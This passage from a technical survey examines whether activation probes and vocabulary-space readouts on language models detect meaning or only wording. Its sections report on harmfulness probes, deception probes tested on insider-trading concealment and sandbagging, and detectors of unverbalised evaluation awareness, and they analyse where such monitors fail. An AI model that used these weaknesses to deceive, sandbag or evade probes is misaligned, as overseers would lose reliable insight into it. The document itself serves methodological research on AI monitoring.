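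These results seem hard to reconcile with *False Sense of Security*, whose probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. The training data probably explain much of the difference. In that study, the harmless training prompts were ordinary instructions and questions, so alarming words occurred almost entirely in the malicious class and a probe could use them to separate the classes. Tsatsos trained on the other XSTest groups, where alarming words occur in both classes and are of little use. The hidden states seem able to support both a probe that relies on alarming words and one that doesn't. *The Illusion of Intent* also found, though only in a small pilot, that training probes on contrasting pairs substantially improved their performance on same-vocabulary prompts.

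A probe that does well on one set of pairs won't necessarily do well on another. Tsatsos also tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, using 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones. AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a text classifier trained on the same XSTest prompts. The Llama-3.1-8B probe beat that classifier by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound dangerous, but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes seem to respond partly to harm and partly to the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

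The replies in a pair can match exactly if the difference lies in the context. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on pairs in which the model's reply was the same simple statement, word for word. One system prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. They averaged the hidden states over the reply, leaving out its last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the completed statement was true. A classifier given only the reply's text would perform at chance. But the hidden states can still contain a trace of the word "deceptive" from the system prompt, so the probes should also be tested on conversations where no such word appears.

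### New words, same label

The complementary test rewords the examples while keeping their meaning. A good set of rewrites includes both classes and shares few predictive words with the training data, and readers who haven't seen the originals should still assign the same labels. Language models make rewriting easy, but their paraphrases may share a style, so the same model should rewrite both classes so that style doesn't distinguish them.

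The edits in *False Sense of Security* show why both classes matter. GPT-4o first replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had scored at least 98% on the original data but recognised only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases correctly.

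The paper concludes that probes learn trigger words and "instructional patterns", meaning the way malicious datasets phrase their requests. The bread experiment supports the claim about phrasing much better than the claim about trigger words, because the probes still flagged most of the edited prompts, which no longer contained the trigger words. Phrasing may also explain the false positives on XSTest. A prompt like "How can I kill a Python process?" contains an alarming word, but it also has the form of a malicious request. Testing harmless questions of the same form without the alarming word would separate the two causes.

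The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret because every paraphrased prompt was harmless, so a classifier that labelled anything unfamiliar as harmless would have scored 100%. A fair test would also need paraphrased harmful prompts. The study's other results suggest that the probes would have missed many of these. After training on one malicious dataset, they detected between 0% and 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench, two other malicious datasets.

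The language models may still represent harm. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of each dataset. They were asked about the original prompts, not the edited ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the probes. Still, the problem seems to lie mainly in what the probes learned from their training data.

Rewording can also expose a probe that has learned a template. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to tell whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences. Most training questions followed one of two templates, beginning "Given the social rule that" or "Considering the outcomes and effects". Shi then wrote 32 questions with new phrasing:

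| Classifier | Accuracy on benchmark questions | Accuracy on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written keyword rule | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Probe on hidden states | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Single-word classifier | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Word-pair classifier | 1.000 | 0.438 |

The keyword rule got 24 of the 32 questions right, the probe 19 and the single-word classifier 16. Shi treats the probe's lead over the trained text classifiers as evidence that it holds information beyond the statistics of the templates, but that lead is only three questions, and the 95% interval for the probe's accuracy, about 0.42 to 0.74, includes chance accuracy.

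The probe had apparently learned something narrower than keywords, close to the templates themselves, so the keyword rule's win does not show that the probe was a keyword detector. Shi points out that a question that appeals to a rule has to indicate this somehow, so some of the words that signal the appeal survive any rewrite. A person could list those words, but the probe missed many of them.

### Holding out words and word families

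Rewriting examples is laborious. *Word-holdout validation* takes less work because it needs no new text. For each example, the experimenter picks the word most likely to reveal its label, removes every example containing that word from the training set, and then tests the trained probe on the held-out example. The probe therefore can't succeed by relying on a link between that word and a label in the training set.

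Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used this check on a question of grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, which linguists call *object control*. In "John promised Mary to leave" it is John, which is *subject control*. The probe has to say who leaves, and it could do so by memorising which verbs behave like "promise". The benchmark had 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, with 32 different main verbs. Ordinary cross-validation left out one sentence at a time, so the same verb often remained in the training data. The stricter version left out every sentence with that verb. The accuracies below are for subject control:

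| Model | One sentence left out | Whole verb left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.750 | 0.306 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.611 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.083 |

On an ordinary test, Qwen3-14B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B would have looked nearly equally good. Lu and colleagues conclude that the large model represents the grammatical relation itself, while probes on the small models rely on which verb appears.

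Holding out a verb should leave a probe guessing, so the scores far below 0.5 need a different explanation. The likely cause is imbalanced training data. All eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb, "versprach" (promised), so holding it out leaves 16 examples of subject control and 24 of object control. A probe that has found nothing useful will tend to predict "object control" and get the German sentences wrong. The same tendency would raise its score on object control, where every model passed the test. Averaging the accuracies for the two types would remove this effect, because a probe that always gave the same answer would score 0.5.

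The Qwen3-14B result is more impressive because the probe had to overcome this imbalance. But the result comes from one large model and 24 sentences, and it depends on which tokens the probe reads. When the probe read hidden states from only the two names, at a somewhat earlier layer, its accuracy was 0.819 with familiar verbs and 0.681 with new ones.

Holding out single words may also be too easy a test, because a probe trained on "kill" can still recognise "slay" from its similar embedding. Holding out whole families of related words, taken from a thesaurus or from clusters of the model's input embeddings, addresses this. A probe on the input embeddings should be tested the same way. If that probe also succeeds on the unseen families, success doesn't require the model to have combined the words into a meaning.

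### Transfer between domains with few shared words

Testing a probe on a new subject removes most of the training vocabulary at once. Successful transfer is good evidence of semantic structure only if the words that predict the label in one domain don't also predict it in the other. Running a text classifier through the same transfer test checks for this. Garg's comparison of truth probes, described earlier, is a clear example, because the probes stayed above chance on the new topic while the text classifier fell to chance.

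*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares probes that flag high-stakes conversations with a classifier based on weighted word counts, the best of several text classifiers the researchers tried on their synthetic training data. On the evaluation datasets, the classifier did significantly worse than their best-known alternative, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The probe had therefore learned something that generalized better than word counts.

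By contrast, Llorente-Saguer found that directions fitted to 100 examples per class still worked on three unfamiliar harm benchmarks in all 12 models. This is encouraging for building a detector, but it is weaker evidence that the directions track meaning, because harmful requests in different benchmarks may well share vocabulary.

Shared phrasing can make transfer look better than it is. Shi trained the moral-framing probe on all but one source of questions and tested it on the one left out. It scored 1.000, 0.900 and 1.000 on three sources and 0.517, no better than guessing, on the fourth. The reported average of 0.967 excludes the fourth source, and including it lowers the average to 0.854. In that source, both kinds of question begin with "Given that", followed by an excuse. The probe transferred to new scenarios only when they came with the familiar templates.

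Pradhan and Goley tested transfer between three subjects that differ much more, namely customer retention, returns on advertising and the prevalence of a disease. In each, a model read a group conversation in which one participant supported a claim with either a suitable statistical method or impressive but irrelevant jargon. Probes for this difference had an average AUROC of 0.83 across domains in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1. Words about customers or viruses can't explain these results, but general statistical vocabulary might, as might style, since the irrelevant version replaced the whole description of the method. Pradhan and Goley themselves say the models represent a "register", the way credible analysis sounds.

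Their probes for impossible statistics support this cautious reading. The valid and impossible versions described the method identically and differed only in the reported numbers, by as little as two characters in the public-health case. In the group conversation, these probes transferred at 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. With only the claim as input, the two versions were usually separable across domains, though sometimes with the sign reversed. The models could evidently represent the difference, but the probes did not detect it in the longer conversation.

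Deception probes offer some of the best evidence that probes can track meaning rather than vocabulary. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trains probes on simple contrasts, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tests them on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues report its AUROCs on the insider-trading and sandbagging tests as above 0.96. The plain facts used in training share little vocabulary with a conversation about concealed trades, so topic words probably don't explain the result. Some cue in the format or tone of the deceptive replies could still help the probes.

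Natarajan and colleagues got more mixed results with the same default instructions and the smaller Gemma 2 9B. The mean AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a dataset where the model had explicit instructions to lie, but only 0.374 on one where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. Training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on the latter dataset to 0.697.

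Across 2,000 versions of the probe, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5%. The words in the model's training replies therefore hardly mattered, which is good evidence against a shortcut based on their content. But choosing the best instructions for each dataset required seeing the test results. A single choice of instructions, made on separate validation data, raised mean performance only from 0.689 to 0.721, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect gains little from better instructions.

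Transfer also depends on where in the text the probe is applied. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, the scores of 0.83 and 0.92 came from the last token of the prompt. With the same models and texts, the same probes scored 0.64 and 0.71 when applied after the model had finished its reasoning.

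## Choosing the layer, token position and vocabulary readout

Pradhan and Goley's probes lost about 20 points of AUROC just from reading the hidden state at a different token. The choice of layer can matter as much, because a hidden state starts as the vector of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. A probe on an early layer can easily pick up the words of the prompt, and a probe on the last few layers can easily pick up the words the model is about to write, so either can be lexical. For example, a late-layer probe that detects an upcoming "I'm sorry" will score well on any dataset where the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the others.

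In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence that contained the word "crookedly". At the token "ook", their readout ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top token changed to "edly", the rest of the word.

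### How word identity changes with depth

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a word-identity probe at every layer of several models. The probe linearly maps a token's hidden state into the input embedding space, and it succeeds if the result is closer to that token's own embedding than to any other. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It then partly recovered, but fell again near the end.

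To measure semantic quality, they took a vector for each sentence from every layer and scored it on MTEB, a set of tasks including classification, retrieval and judging how similar two sentences are. On most types of task, except clustering and reranking, the scores dipped at around 40% to 60% of the depth and recovered later. If the layers simply traded word identity for meaning, the scores would have risen where word identity fell. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the very last.

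Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether wording or meaning determines which sentences lie close together. Each item had an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the anchor's words with a different meaning. For the anchor "a black dog beside a white cat", the paraphrase might be "a pale cat next to a dog with dark fur" and the distractor "a white dog beside a black cat". A layer passed if the anchor and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures became less common in later layers but never disappeared. Even models trained to embed sentences by meaning struggled when the distractor changed an attribute or a relation, though they were nearly perfect when only a named entity changed.

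This is less damaging for probes than it sounds. Distance depends on every dimension of the hidden state, while a probe can learn to ignore the dimensions that encode wording if wording doesn't predict the labels in its training data.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested 25 models for two kinds of information about a word. A *lexeme* is the dictionary word, so "walk" and "walked" share one. *Inflection* is the grammatical form, which "walked" shares with "jumped". In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in early layers and did worse with depth, though large generative models lost less than older encoder models such as BERT. In Turkish, lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Inflection stayed readable at every depth, with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy in English. Lexeme probes may have done worse partly because their task was harder,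 since there are far more lexemes than inflections and most errors involved rare words.

Word identity probably lasts so long because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and 0.6 to 0.9 on the hidden state.

Lexeme selectivity was near zero throughout, and Li and Subramani infer that the high early accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. But selectivity could hardly have been high here, because each word form nearly always has the same lexeme, just as it always has the same random label in a control task. Any probe that recognises words will therefore do well on both tasks.

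The result on inflection is more of a problem for safety probes. If a dataset's harmful prompts are mostly commands and its harmless ones are mostly past-tense descriptions, a probe could tell them apart by grammar at any layer, so choosing a deeper layer wouldn't remove the shortcut.

### What each position can contain

Because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, the hidden state at the first word can't reflect the rest of the request. The last token before the reply is usually a fixed formatting token, so its earliest hidden states are nearly the same for every prompt, and information about the words of the request reaches it only through later layers. In the early layers, the average hidden state over all positions is close to a bag of words.

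*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of a lexical position. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised that it was being evaluated, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested whether classifiers could predict the sign from earlier hidden states. On BBH, a benchmark of reasoning problems, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so any classifier that read the first word could score very well on this benchmark.

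Small changes in position or layer can greatly change a probe's score. One of their probes scored 0.931 on BBH just before the model began to reason and 0.427 at the start of the reasoning, though it also used a slightly earlier layer at the second position (9 instead of 14, out of 64). At later positions inside the reply, Donnelly and colleagues had fewer and less balanced examples because they had to discard replies in which the sign had already appeared.

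### Three readouts

A vocabulary-space classifier also needs a way to turn the hidden state into token scores. The three main readouts all finish with the model's own normalisation and output head, and differ in what they do to the hidden state h_ℓ first:

| Readout | Formula | Where the extra map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W_U Norm(h_ℓ)) | No extra map |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W_U Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)) | Training to match the model's final output |
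| Jacobian lens | softmax(W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)) | Average effect of h_ℓ on final-layer states |

The logit lens assumes that the remaining layers leave the state more or less unchanged. This is reasonable near the end of the network, but earlier layers may encode the same information along different directions. The tuned lens learns a matrix A_ℓ and a bias b_ℓ for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final next-token probabilities as closely as possible. This method assumes that whatever best predicts the output also describes the state.

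The Jacobian lens measures influence instead. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the hidden state at layer ℓ for every position t.
2. Compute the derivative of the final-layer state at each position t′, from t onwards, with respect to the state at t.
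3. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

In symbols, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t. Averaging keeps the effect that a direction usually has on later output and smooths out effects specific to any one prompt. But it assumes that one linear map can stand in for all the remaining layers in every context.

In the toy model with the tokens "sorry", "cannot", "sure" and "the", suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. The harmful request that ends at (7, 1) is then at (1, 7) in an earlier layer. The logit lens gives it −0.8 on the list "sorry, cannot", which is the score the harmless request should get. The Jacobian here is the matrix that swaps the coordinates, so the Jacobian lens recovers (7, 1) and the correct score of 4.0.

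A probe with freely fitted weights would have separated the two requests with either readout, so the choice of lens matters mostly for classifiers that rely on a fixed list of words.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the averaging by relating the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout in the least-squares sense. It uses a version of Stein's lemma, which links average derivatives to covariances for normally distributed data. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects to a derivation of this kind because real hidden states have heavy tails and a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* includes terms for such departures from normality, so the dispute is about how large they are in practice.

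### How the output head enters each readout

Every readout ends with a multiplication by W_U, so each can import the head's regularities. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the Jacobian lens's logit for a token w:

z_w = ⟨J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w, h_ℓ⟩ / r(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here u_w is the token's row of the output head, Γ is the learned scaling in the final normalisation, and r is the root mean square of the translated state. If two words have nearly the same row, they get nearly the same direction at every layer, whatever the model is computing there. The same is true of the logit lens, where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

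Another weakness of the tuned lens is that its bias is the same for every prompt, so the bias can improve predictions just by reflecting how common each token is, without using the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the bias made the tuned lens almost identical to the logit lens in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The bias does little to distinguish prompts, but it can fill the list of top tokens with plausible words. The Jacobian lens also has problems in these layers, because its token directions collapse into a small subspace and many scores move together.

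Gurnee and colleagues compared the three readouts on six sets of prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as identifying Mars on the way to the answer "red". The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate word best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on four. The tuned lens came last because it tended to give the final answer instead. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. They also found that the Jacobian lens gave persistent, abstract content mainly between about 38% and 92% of the depth.

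All three readouts work one token at a time, a limitation the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out. In a scenario about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragment "black". A person reading the transcript can guess the rest, but a classifier with "black" on its list can't distinguish blackmail from the colour.

### A word-list detector of evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognise, without saying so, that they are being tested, and Gurnee and colleagues built a simple detector for this. It takes the Jacobian lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation", subtracts the average for 100 unrelated control words, and averages the difference over the middle layers. A log-probability is a logit minus a term shared by the whole vocabulary, which the subtraction removes. At each layer, the detector is therefore a linear probe on the normalised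 state, with weights set by the choice of words.

The control words cancel anything that raises all words equally. But they are common concrete nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar", so a text that merely favours abstract or literary vocabulary could also raise the score. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary discussion of fiction might do so.

They tested the detector at the start of the model's turns in auditing transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. Another system, which describes hidden states in sentences, had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness. The detector separated these from a sample of 594 other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. The flags are not ground truth, and both systems could be responding to the same artificial-sounding text. Because flagged positions are so rare, a detector threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of the other positions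 would produce about 940 false alarms, nearly five for every position the other system flagged.

Rewriting evaluation prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score on all eleven test suites, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. A detector of evaluation awareness should produce this drop, but so would a detector of artificial wording, because the rewrites changed the words.

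The section sign in Donnelly and colleagues' model provides labels that don't depend on another method of reading hidden states. Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, each averaged over layers 24 to 58, the range from the original paper. The table compares two of these readouts with their best linear probe and with an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. All the AUROCs are for the token position just before the model begins to reason.

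| Test set | "Fictional, simulation" minus controls | Evaluation words minus deployment words | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

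The two-word detector did little better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the section sign mostly tracks exam-like questions. Across prompts, the section sign correlated at 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and at −0.09 with its remarks about a user's intention to test it. The detector's two words, "fictional" and "simulation", suit staged scenarios better than multiple-choice questions, while the longer list also includes "exam" and "score".

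The 0.717 is probably too high, because it is the score of the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions, and Donnelly and colleagues chose that combination using the same scores. To check the linear probes, they put 12 neutral directions through the same layer selection. At this position the neutral directions averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, above the best real probe's 0.661.

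### The failed replication on GPT-2

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. It measures how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, their ranks differed by only one place. The implementation seems sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_ℓ was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched direct measurements.

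This result agrees with the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They consider this an advantage because they want the lens to show intermediate steps. The replication did not test intermediate steps.

A shortage of data is a weaker defence of the lens. The replication fitted it on 30 passages and then on 150, compared with 1,000 in the original, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on as few as 10 beat the other two lenses. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case, since the post notes that the logit lens works unusually well on it. Leaving out the first positions of each passage when fitting the Jacobian improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, so a few unusual positions had apparently distorted the average.

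The scores for later tokens are harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens is meant to show what the model might output later. On GPT-2 small, it did worse than the logit lens on each of the following five tokens, by a factor of several thousand in probability. Many of those tokens were probably words like "the", so the result counts somewhat less against the lens. Donnelly and colleagues' results are a better guide for larger models. A Jacobian-lens readout had the highest median of the methods they tried, though it was still not reliable.

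The post also shows how token frequency can mislead. Both lenses add a constant to each token's score, and these constants had a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency. Removing them worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910. With only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries kept, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it gave only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces.

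### Good probes with unreadable weights

A probe can also predict well while its weights correspond to no sensible words. One can multiply a probe's weight vector by the output head, as with a hidden state, and list the highest-scoring tokens. Gurnee and colleagues show why this list may be uninformative. They built a probe for past tense and removed the part that a combination of 25 token directions could best reproduce. Real past-tense sentences still raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while the word "past" remained far down the Jacobian lens's ranking. When they instead told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, the name of the tense rose in the readout, but the probe's score barely changed.

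Ordinary fitting can also make a probe's weights unreadable. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state contains harm plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, although the second has nothing to do with harm. The list of top tokens includes words that happen to align with the noise direction. Unreadable weights are no reason to reject a probe that performs well on new wording.

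Systems that describe hidden states in sentences avoid the one-token limit but are open to an objection similar to the one lexical probes face. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of a hidden state, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from it. Because the state contains so much information about the input, repeating or continuing the prompt may be a good way to make the state easy to rebuild. Gurnee and colleagues saw this with a related system that produces short phrases. At most positions the phrases read like continuations of the surrounding text, though at punctuation and closing tags they often commented on the situation. The activation oracle that Donnelly and colleagues tested separated the BBH prompts almost perfectly at the first word, when it had only that word to go on.

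A fair baseline is to give a language model the same question and only the text up to that position. If its answers are as accurate as those based on the description, the description adds nothing to what the text already shows.

### Fixing the choices before the test

Sixty layers, ten positions and three readouts give 1,800 combinations, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. The following procedure limits this:

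1. Split the prompts into training, validation and test sets before computing any scores. Keep prompts that share an alarming word or a template in the same set, so the validation scores favour layers that cope with new wording.
2. Choose the position to suit the question. For the harmfulness of a request, the last formatting token before the reply is a good default, because the model has read the whole request and the token is the same for every prompt.
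3. Choose the layer without the test set. One way is to fix it in advance: *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth. The other is to take the layer with the best validation score, as Donnelly and colleagues did for their probes, using labels from separate benchmarks.
4. For a vocabulary readout, also write down the lens, the word list and the control words. Look at the top tokens for some validation prompts. If the same few tokens lead every list, the readout is mostly showing frequency.
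5. Check both lexical ends at the chosen layer. A text-only baseline on the same split covers the words of the prompt. For the words of the reply, score the probe separately on harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. If it gets most of these wrong, it is probably detecting refusal.
6. Put a hundred or so random directions through the same selection, and compare the probe with their 95th percentile as well as with 0.5.
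7. Freeze every choice and score the test set once. Scores for other layers and positions are worth publishing afterwards, but a better layer found that way needs a new test set.

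## Testing whether the output head supplies the result

Once an experimenter has fixed the layer, position and readout, only the output head of a vocabulary-space classifier is left to test. One way to test it is to scramble the head, refit the classifier and see whether the score falls. The choice of scramble matters, because some scrambles can't change a refitted classifier's score even when the head matters a great deal. The experimenter can identify these with a little algebra.

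### A classifier on logits is a linear probe

Let h be the normalised hidden state, with d numbers, and let the head W_U have V rows. A linear classifier on all the logits has a weight vector a with V entries. Its score, leaving out the offset, is

a · (W_U h) = (W_Uᵀ a) · h

The right-hand side is a linear probe on h with weights u = W_Uᵀ a, so every linear classifier on the logits is also a linear probe on the hidden state. Every linear probe on the hidden state is also a linear classifier on the logits if W_U has *full column rank*, which means that any change in h changes at least one logit. In that case, infinitely many choices of a produce any given u, because V is larger than d. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier with 128,256 weights on the logits can express exactly the same functions as a probe with 4,096 weights on h.

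So if a logit classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts on new data, the hidden states separate them linearly, regardless of the output head. The comparison probe has to read the normalised state, because that is what the head receives, and the logits have to be raw. Gemma-4 applies a nonlinear cap to its logits, so *Sparse Readout Prism* left it out of its comparison with simpler methods.

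### The solution that training favours

Two classifiers that can express the same rules may still learn different ones. A common recipe, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out for its own probes, minimises the average logistic loss plus α times the squared length of the weight vector. For a probe on hidden states, that length is |u|². For a classifier on logits it is |a|², and training picks the shortest a that produces a given u:

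a = W_U (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ u, with squared length uᵀ (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ u

The d × d matrix in the middle, G = W_Uᵀ W_U, determines which directions u get a large penalty and which get a small one.

Take two-dimensional states and G = diag(8, 1). A weight of 1 on the first coordinate costs 1/8 and a weight of 1 on the second costs 1, so the second is eight times as expensive. Suppose the first coordinate records violent vocabulary and the second records harmful intent. The harmful training prompts sit at (1, 2) and the harmless ones at (−1, −2), so intent is the stronger signal. The ordinary probe learns weights in proportion to (1, 2). The classifier on logits learns weights in proportion to G(1, 2) = (8, 2). After scaling both so that the training prompts score 1 and −1, they give:

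| Prompt | State | Ordinary probe, u = (0.20, 0.40) | Classifier on logits, u = (0.67, 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, violent words (training) | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, mild words (training) | (−1, −2) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Harmful, mild words | (−1, 2) | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| Harmless, violent words | (1, −2) | −0.60 | 0.33 |

The two classifiers agree on every training prompt but disagree on both kinds of new prompt, where the classifier on logits is wrong. Here, changing α affects only the length of the weight vectors, not their direction.

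The head can also help. With G = diag(1, 8), the classifier on logits could use the intent direction with smaller weights. It would give the harmful prompt in mild words 0.94, which is correct and more confident than the ordinary probe's 0.60. A helpful G might be why probes on the logits slightly beat probes on the last few layers' hidden states in *The First to Know*.

This preference matters more when labels are scarce. With 400 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, so the penalty determines which solution training finds. The preference remains without the penalty, because gradient descent on a, starting from zero, moves u along G times the usual gradient. In the example above, it learns the vocabulary coordinate eight times as fast.

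### How uneven real heads are

A *singular value decomposition* sorts the directions of hidden-state space by how strongly the head amplifies them. A unit step along a direction with singular value σ changes the logit vector by a length of σ, and a unit weight on that direction costs 1/σ². Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, published the largest singular values of three heads. Squaring their ratios gives the relative costs:

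| Head | Largest singular value | Second | Twentieth | Cost of second direction, relative to first | Cost of twentieth, relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | about 32 | 15 | about 160 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 14.31 | 35 | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 5.07 | 3.6 | 18 |

A ratio of eight is therefore modest. Ratios like these could easily change which of two equally predictive cues a classifier learns, although the choice also depends on how much the prompts differ along each direction, since a larger difference needs less weight.

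Much of the first direction's size may come from a shift shared by all the logits. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found that the top singular direction nearly coincides with the average of all the head's rows. Moving a state along this average row raises the average logit. Softmax cancels anything added equally to every logit, so the shared shift doesn't affect the model's predictions, but a classifier on raw logits can easily use it. Subtracting each prompt's average logit from its logits removes the shift.

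*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes this correction before sorting the directions, and also folds the normalisation's learned weights into the head. It finds that the smallest singular directions, which the penalty discourages most, are among those the model relies on heavily to predict words. A classifier on logits may therefore neglect information that the model uses.

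### Controls for a classifier that uses every logit

With this penalty, the fitted classifier's predictions depend on the head only through G, because training depends on the logit vectors only through their dot products, and the dot product for two states h and h′ is hᵀGh′. Changing the head without changing G therefore can't change the refitted classifier's predictions.

| Change to the head | New G | Effect on a refitted classifier |
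|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the token rows | G | None |
| Rotate vocabulary space | G | None |
| Rotate the head in hidden-state space by R | RᵀGR | Other directions become cheap |
| Replace the head with a random matrix | Nearly a multiple of the identity | Close to an ordinary linear probe |
| Replace the head with W_U G^(−1/2) | Identity | Exactly an ordinary linear probe |

Shuffling the output head's rows can't show whether the head supplies the result. The shuffle gives "sorry" the vector for "banana", but refitting the classifier moves its weights to the new positions. Performance therefore doesn't drop, even if the result depends on the head.

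Rotating the output head in hidden-state space is a valid control if the hidden states are left unchanged. The rotation preserves the head's singular values but assigns them to different directions. If the real head outperforms nearly all of, say, 100 random rotations, the directions it favours suit the task.

A random matrix also keeps all the information in the state, so the score shouldn't fall to chance. If the matrix has independent normal entries and the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's head, the L2 penalty for reading a direction of the state through it varies by only a factor of about two. Probing through a random head is therefore much like running an ordinary linear probe on the state, which is simpler.

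The experimenter can avoid fitting 128,256 weights by multiplying each state by G^(1/2). This gives d numbers whose dot products match those of the logits, so a penalised classifier on these numbers makes the same predictions as one on the logits. The experimenter should use the validation prompts to choose α separately for each head. Otherwise a head with larger entries gets a weaker effective penalty, and the comparison partly measures that difference in penalty.

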